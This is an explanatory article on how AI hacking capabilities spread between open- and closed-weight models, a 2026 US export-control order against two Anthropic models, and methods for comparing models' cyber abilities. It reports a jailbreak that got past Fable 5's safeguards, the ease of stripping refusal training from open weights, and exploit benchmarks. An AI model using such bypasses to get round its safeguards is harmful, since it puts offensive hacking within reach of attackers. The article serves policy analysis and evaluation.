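# How AI capabilities spread across open and closed models, and what that means for export controls on a single model

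## What does it mean for a capability to spread from one AI model to others?

A capability of an AI model is a task the model can carry out, along with how well it does so and under what conditions. A capability has spread when more than one model has it, whether later developers copied the first model, for instance by training their own model on its outputs, or got there independently. Capabilities rarely stay with the model that first shows them. For example, one company trains a model that finds software flaws better than any before it, and some months later other companies have models that do the same.

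This causes trouble for any law that restricts a single model, because the harm the law aims to prevent comes from a capability that other models may also have. In June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the level of capability at issue was "widely available from other models". That claim can mean at least three different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how people get access to a model and of what an export control restricts.

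### Weights and access

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs become useful. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights, a description of how to combine them, and enough computers can run the model.

A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the file private. Outsiders use it through a hosted service, either by typing into an app or by having their own software send requests over an API (application programming interface). The model runs on computers operated by the developer or a partner, and users receive its answers but not its weights. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can log or block requests, close accounts or take the whole model offline.

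With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think the label is wrong for most of them because the training data and training code stay private. The report lists seven levels of release, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs (some of which let customers train the model further), to unrestricted publication of weights, data and code. For anyone trying to control a capability, the most important change between levels is when the weights become downloadable.

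Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe an asymmetry in which a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. After release, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

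A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes leading open-weight models. Newer figures suggest that the barrier is lower than Tse and colleagues imply. In late 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, attack simulated corporate networks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). That figure presumably leaves out the skill needed to set everything up, but the price alone would not stop many people.

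### What a model can do and what a user can get

Most developers add safeguards to their models. Some are in the weights, because the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside the model: classifiers (smaller AI systems that scan traffic and block what looks harmful), monitoring for patterns of abuse, and rules about who may have an account.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was open to the general public, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, but Anthropic said the same model, sold as Mythos 5, had the strongest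 cyber capabilities in the world.

If one tester reports that Fable 5 can hack and another reports that it can't, both may be right, because one is describing the weights and the other the product. Comparisons between companies have the same ambiguity. If a rival's model does a task in a laboratory with its filters switched off, the rival has the capability, but its customers may not be able to use it. Test results also depend on effort. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, and a half-hearted test can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

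A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. It gives a user access to abilities the model already had, often only a small part of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Comparisons with other models should cover only what the jailbreak exposed, and a narrow jailbreak may expose nothing that weaker models don't already offer.

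Users of an open-weight model can get nearly everything the model is capable of. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run any classifier alongside it. Refusal training is kept in the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In practice, there may be little to undo, since Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

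### What an export control does

An export control bars certain goods, software or technical knowledge from going abroad, or to foreign nationals, without the government's permission. Three U.S. departments share responsibility for these controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers restrictions that follow from sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use rules.

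Export controls usually work through a licence requirement, which falls short of a ban, at least on paper. The exporter applies, and officials consider the item, the recipient and the intended use before approving the application, refusing it, or approving it with conditions. BIS can impose the requirement on a published category of items, in which case it applies to every company that makes them. It can also write privately to one company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction, which lawyers call an "is informed" requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the June order as one of these. Such a letter can restrict one company's model without restricting an equally capable model from a competitor.

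BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export, to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a colleague from India on a work visa, the law treats the drawings as exported to India. The designer's firm needs a licence only if sending the drawings to India would require one, and it needs none if the colleague has a US green card.

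The licensing procedure for deemed exports suits employers. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limit each application to one foreign person and require a passport, a visa and a résumé. BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and the applicant accepts the conditions. A firm can do this for a few dozen foreign engineers, but the provider of a hosted model cannot file an application for every user worldwide, so the licence requirement works as a ban.

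It is unsettled whether these rules cover hosted access, where a foreign user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that BIS has so far treated a "release" as something that reveals the underlying technology, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. It predicts that Commerce will respond by pointing to distillation: access might leak the technology because users can put enormous numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the replies. Handing over the weights themselves is an easier case, and is probably a release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from an American law firm, already warned that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee merely uses an internal tool that calls a controlled model in the background.

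### Three meanings of "other models can do it too"

In an invented example, an American company offers a closed-weight model, Heron, that can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. The government bars foreign nationals from using it, and the company objects that other models can do the same.

Suppose it has in mind Plover, a closed-weight model that another American company hosts behind its own safeguards. The government can deal with Plover by sending a second letter, but it may not need to. If Plover's classifiers reliably block network attacks, a foreign user can't get from Plover what the Heron order was meant to withhold, and the complaint is mainly about unequal treatment. The complaint is more serious if Plover does the task for anyone who asks. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability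 and that publicly available models could find the software flaws in question without a bypass.

Now suppose the company means Teal, whose weights anyone can download. A letter to Teal's developer wouldn't affect the copies already in circulation. A foreign user who loses Heron can run Teal on rented machines, with no classifier to block requests and nobody logging them. Restricting Heron still disadvantages that user if Heron is more reliable, cheaper, or easier to set up, but the argument is then only about how much that difference matters. Bengio and colleagues call this quantity marginal risk, the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

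The company may instead mean Curlew, which a foreign developer trained and hosts abroad. American officials have little power over that developer. Curlew may well have safeguards, but its developer chooses them, under a foreign government. How much this weakens the case for restricting Heron depends on whom the restriction was supposed to stop. If the aim was to keep the capability from Curlew's home government, it has probably failed already. If the aim was to keep it from criminals, Curlew's safeguards might work tolerably well, and the sensible next step would be diplomacy. Export controls have long faced this problem. The United States and its main European allies began coordinating their lists of embargoed goods in 1949 because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the controls would have been ineffective otherwise.

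A model can fit more than one of these descriptions, and can move between them. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Between those dates, the model was beyond the reach of American law, but Moonshot still controlled access to it. OpenAI, an American company, released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025. The US government could in principle have intervened with OpenAI before that release, but it has no means of recalling the copies downloaded since.

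How far a capability has spread also depends heavily on the date. In April 2026, two closed-weight models from rival companies, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, so one company's lead over its closest competitor can be very short. Downloadable models take months longer to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar lag.

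By December, AISI had directly compared a Chinese open-weight model with Mythos 5, one of the restricted models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range, and results about hacking don't carry over to biology or any other field. But when foreign users lost access to Mythos 5 in June, nobody could download a model with comparable hacking ability. By the end of November, anyone with the hardware to run a close substitute could download one for free.

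AISI treats these months as time for defenders with the best closed-weight models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Restricting one model may give defenders more time if it slows attackers down, but defenders lose some of that time if they lose access too.

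## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. One week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their strongest models for up to a month of government vetting before release. Taking part was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that US officials and Britain's AISI had reviewed Fable 5 before launch, and that Anthropic maintains the government explicitly approved its release.

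The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. They also quarrelled over who had access to Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration approved a list of 111 recipients and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it threatened export controls after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off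 a global telecoms firm without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was an odd source for the complaint because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the complaint came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else, while a source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

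On Friday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that would remove the safeguards entirely. The officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They wanted the model withdrawn. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said that nobody begged, and that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without explaining the threat. If the Anthropic side has its times right, about four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, which is long enough for both hours of discussion and a 90-minute deadline.

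The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models stayed online.

### The letter and the reasons behind it

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before making either model available "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy of the letter. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no end date.

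Reporters who saw the letter disagree about whether it gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg News found no explanation of why they were needed. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Both descriptions seem fair, because Lutnick named the users he was worried about but didn't explain what they would do with the models or what evidence he had. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

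Officials gave fuller reasons elsewhere, mostly anonymously, and these aren't very consistent. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said publicly that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A source quoted in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in the White House raised this during their talks about the bypass and the controls.

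A better filter would address the first of these worries. It would not protect unpatched government computers or help if a hostile group had gained access to Mythos, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had relaxed for its partners.

In response to the objection that other models could do the same, one official said that other models on the market posed less of a risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Any future model that crossed that level would have to go through the government before release. Both the official and Anthropic could be right, because the official was comparing everything the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was comparing only what the bypass had exposed.

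Anthropic and the administration contradict each other on what the bypass exposed. Anthropic says it exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which relies largely on officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that is true, a comparison limited to the Amazon report misses most of the problem. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government, and officials gave no public evidence that the full abilities had been unlocked.

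### Was there an export to control?

Commerce had often sent "is informed" letters before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chips or chip-making equipment with possible links to weapons programmes. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

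Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process the Act sets out and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

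The harder problem for Commerce is whether hosted use counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might be controlling. The weights are the easiest case, but they never leave the servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass. The government might instead be controlling the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay argues, however, that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

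In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass the bill.

If Commerce points to distillation, it can quote Anthropic, which has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers extract capabilities by querying its models in bulk. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that computers can run. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from the object code to the source. The rules still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not counted as releasing it.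 The analogy is good, but it is weaker if distillation is easier than reverse engineering, as Anthropic's complaints suggest it may be.

Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein calls the framework plausible on its face, but he thinks Commerce could justify cutting off all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

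### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later, the four members of Congress asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard. They requested a reply by 26 June.

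On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

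Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the worry was who might end up with the technology, but seems backwards if the worry was Fable 5's faulty filter. Officials can vet a list of companies but not the general public, so for Fable 5 they had to rely on Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic therefore trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

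Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

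Anthropic published a more detailed set of commitments on the same day. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign engineers to help the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. It is also drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These commitments are not licence conditions in the usual sense, but Anthropic has good reason to keep them after losing its two best models for more than two weeks.

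It is hard to say which of these steps persuaded the government. Lutnick said publicly that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, and that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that the specific changes or assurances behind the decision were unclear. The word "approve" is striking because the executive order of 2 June had created no approval process.

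Fable 5 became available to users worldwide again on 1 July. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners, in the United States and abroad, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

### Anthropic's replication test

On 12 June, Anthropic offered little evidence for its claim that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It published more evidence on 30 June. According to Anthropic, Amazon's report showed Fable 5 identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on both tasks.

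Anthropic said that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it named three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. It said that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, and it named eight: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and five of its own Claude models (Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).

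Anthropic named Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and four other models only for the exploit. It didn't say whether they could also find the vulnerabilities, or whether it had asked them to. Its results therefore don't show that these models can do everything in Amazon's report. Finding a flaw in a large body of code can be much harder than demonstrating one that somebody has already pointed out.

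Anthropic also did not claim that any of the eight models could match Mythos 5. In the same post, it said that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The test covered only one report and the few flaws described in it. Commerce could in principle have sent further letters restricting every model except Kimi K2.7, since the other seven are closed-weight products of two American companies.

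Anthropic didn't give its prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. A model "could identify" a flaw whether it finds it once in fifty tries or every time, but an attacker would much prefer the more reliable model. Anthropic also didn't specify what tools the models had, or whether it ran its competitors' models with their usual safeguards on. On 12 June it had said that public models could find the flaws without any bypass, which suggests that ordinary users could have used them to do so, but it didn't repeat this for each model in the later test.

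Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it had just filed confidentially to go public and the order had taken its best products off the market. Some outsiders supported its position. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on an international export-control agreement, read third-party research on Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic had given her, and concluded that nobody had got round the model's protections against hacking. She and the other signatories of the open letter also maintained that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories work in the field every day, so their view is worth considering, but they were campaigning against the controls at the time.

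The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, was the obvious body to judge the dispute. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick's order had treated as a danger, which makes it harder to believe that six companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. But CAISI's reported assessment was about how well Fable 5 resists misuse. Anthropic did not report that CAISI had repeated the comparison with other models or endorsed its result.

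## How do you show that two models have the same capability?

Anthropic named models that, in its June test, could do what Fable 5 had done, but it did not report success rates, budgets or tools. Without those, nobody can tell how close the models were. A sound test starts with a task and a definition of success. The tester then runs both models repeatedly under comparable conditions and reports how often each succeeded and how much of the difference could be luck.

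UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a preliminary assessment published on 23 July, compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the leading US models on two cyber tests and found it well behind on both. Moonshot had released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
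| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All of these numbers are from July. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better later in the year.

### Stating the task

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Progress is measured in 16 steps. The early steps only require the model to reach the faulty code and trigger the bug. In later steps, it must gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox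 (a walled-off area meant to contain attacks), then break out of the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. Software checks every step, so the score doesn't rely on the model's own report of success.

The score includes partial progress, which is how K3 scored 32% without completing an exploit. A claim that two models are equal therefore has to specify the step at which they are equal. In Lee and Brumley's own runs, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the faulty code on 40 of the 41 tasks and Mythos Preview reached it on all 41, mainly because the patch shows where to look. At the highest step, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 tasks and Haiku on none.

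"The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to stealing data, and TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. So although K3 reached step 17 on average, it hadn't necessarily done half the work.

Even a simple pass or fail depends on what the tester accepts as a pass. ExploitGym, another benchmark, asks models to break into a target using a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the string on 226 tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 36, a ratio of about six to one. If a pass also requires the model to have used the specified flaw, the totals drop to 157 and 15, and the ratio rises to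 about ten to one.

The task also has to be hard enough to separate the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the belief that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Models with similar scores on an easy test may still differ widely on harder tasks. Tests keep becoming too easy because models are improving faster than people can write new ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last years are "saturated in months".

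### Choosing the comparison models

Which models to compare depends on the claim. If a company says foreigners can already download something as good as its restricted model, the tester should compare the restricted model with the strongest open-weight models available at the time. The K3 assessment included GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the range, so K3 was a clear advance among Chinese models, though still far behind the American ones.

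The two institutes published a single average for the US models, covering "the most cyber-capable models". The average shows that K3 was behind the frontier, but we can't tell from it whether K3 matched any particular US model. The answer depends heavily on which US model is used for comparison. Under Lee and Brumley's standard conditions in May, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 tasks, while GPT-5.5, one of the models Anthropic pointed to in June, achieved it on none. K3's zero looks poor beside Mythos Preview's result but unremarkable beside GPT-5.5's.

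Testers should report the exact version of each model they compare. Epoch AI found that some people who called GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview equal were using results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

### Equalising the effort

A model with better tools or more time will usually do better, so the tester has to control both. ExploitBench gives every model the same six tools, the same prompt and at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. Lee and Brumley rejected a spending limit because it penalises expensive models, and a time limit because it penalises models whose provider is slow on the day of the test. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

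Each run on "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A token limit disadvantages models that think at length, just as a turn limit disadvantages models that work in many small steps. Evaluators can address this by showing results at several token budgets. For its ranges, AISI plots the steps completed against the tokens used, which shows whether a model had stalled or was still making progress when it reached the limit. For its shorter tasks, AISI also checked that each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight models under a much larger token limit.

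Testing models under identical conditions can still favour one of them. In a variant of ExploitBench, the software coaches the model during the run, for example by telling it to continue if it stops early. Coaching raised the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory from 13 to 22. The number fell from 16 to 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Using the same set-up for every model isolates the model's contribution, but tuning the set-up to each model is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

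### Safeguards on or off

AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed-weight models to measure what the models could do at their best. They didn't have to do this for K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table above therefore compares K3 with US models that lack the safeguards of their public versions. K3 may well be more useful to a customer whose hacking requests are all blocked by the US models' safeguards.

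A company needs test results with a rival model's safeguards on to show that anyone can already use that model for a task, and results with them off to show that the model is as capable as its own. Either way, the tester should record refusals separately from failures, because a model that refuses a task may be able to do it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI retested it on those tasks before scoring them.

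### From one success to a success rate

K3 achieved full code execution on 0 of 41 tasks, but its true success rate could be somewhat above zero. If it has a probability *p* of completing an exploit on any task of this kind, the chance that it fails all 41 is (1 − *p*)^41. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so 7% is the 95% upper bound on its success rate. The calculation treats the tasks as independent and equally hard. They aren't, so 7% is only a rough limit on the average. The leading models' 20 of 41 is about 49%, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

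The number of completed runs of "The Last Ones" is weaker evidence, because each model had only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. If K3 and the model with six successes were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 6% of the time. For the model with seven successes, it would occur 2% of the time. The average step reached is more informative because it also counts failed runs.

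K3's one success in ten runs shows that it can finish the range, but not that it will do so often. With so few runs, whether a model is reported as able to finish depends heavily on luck. If K3's true success rate is 10%, it had about a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and the institutes would then have reported that it couldn't finish the range.

A low success rate limits a user less when the user can try many times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.1, ten tries give a 65% chance, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs three tries to pass 90%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time needs two. AISI put the cost of a full run of the range at about $46 for GLM-5.2. If K3 cost the same, 22 tries would cost about $1,000, which a criminal group could afford.

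But extra tries help only if they are independent. A model that gets stuck at the same step for the same reason every time won't get past it by starting over. Failing must also have little consequence for the attacker. Someone developing an exploit can test it all night on their own machine, so a 10% success rate there may be nearly as dangerous as a 60% one. Someone who has broken into a company's network may get only one or two tries before the company notices. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes retrying look safer than in a real attack.

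It isn't always clear which of these a published score measures. ExploitBench's headline result combines each model's best achievements over three runs. A model with a one-in-three chance of completing each task in any one run would complete about 70% of the tasks on that measure. Lee and Brumley chose it because they want to know the most a model can do, and they report reliability separately. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 tasks, typically in two runs out of three.

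### When the tester already knows the answer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic could describe only a few of them, because over 99% were still unfixed. Those few included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. These became the test cases for whether other models could find such flaws.

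Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, responded within two days with *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small, cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, with some explanation of where its input came from. All eight spotted the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, results ranged from a complete explanation to a confident statement that the code was safe. The experiment became popular with sceptics. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, for instance, cites it to argue that Mythos Preview may not be unique.

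Fort already knew where the flaws were, which weakens his evidence. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and most of the work is deciding which ones to examine. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and turned up several dozen findings besides the famous flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the smaller figure understates the cost of finding it. Fort's prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound", which is central to the OpenBSD flaw. He acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve unaided.

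A reader then gave one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with his other models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and the smaller of two open-weight OpenAI models flagged the corrected code as faulty in all three runs. Only the larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120b, judged both versions correctly every time. This undermines much of the original result, because a model that reports a flaw in any code will appear to detect every known flaw. Tests of this kind need to include sound code too.

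*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, measured how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep ran each of five models eight times on the whole file containing a flaw, then eight times on the faulty function alone. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 runs with the whole file and in all 8 with only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time it was given just the function.

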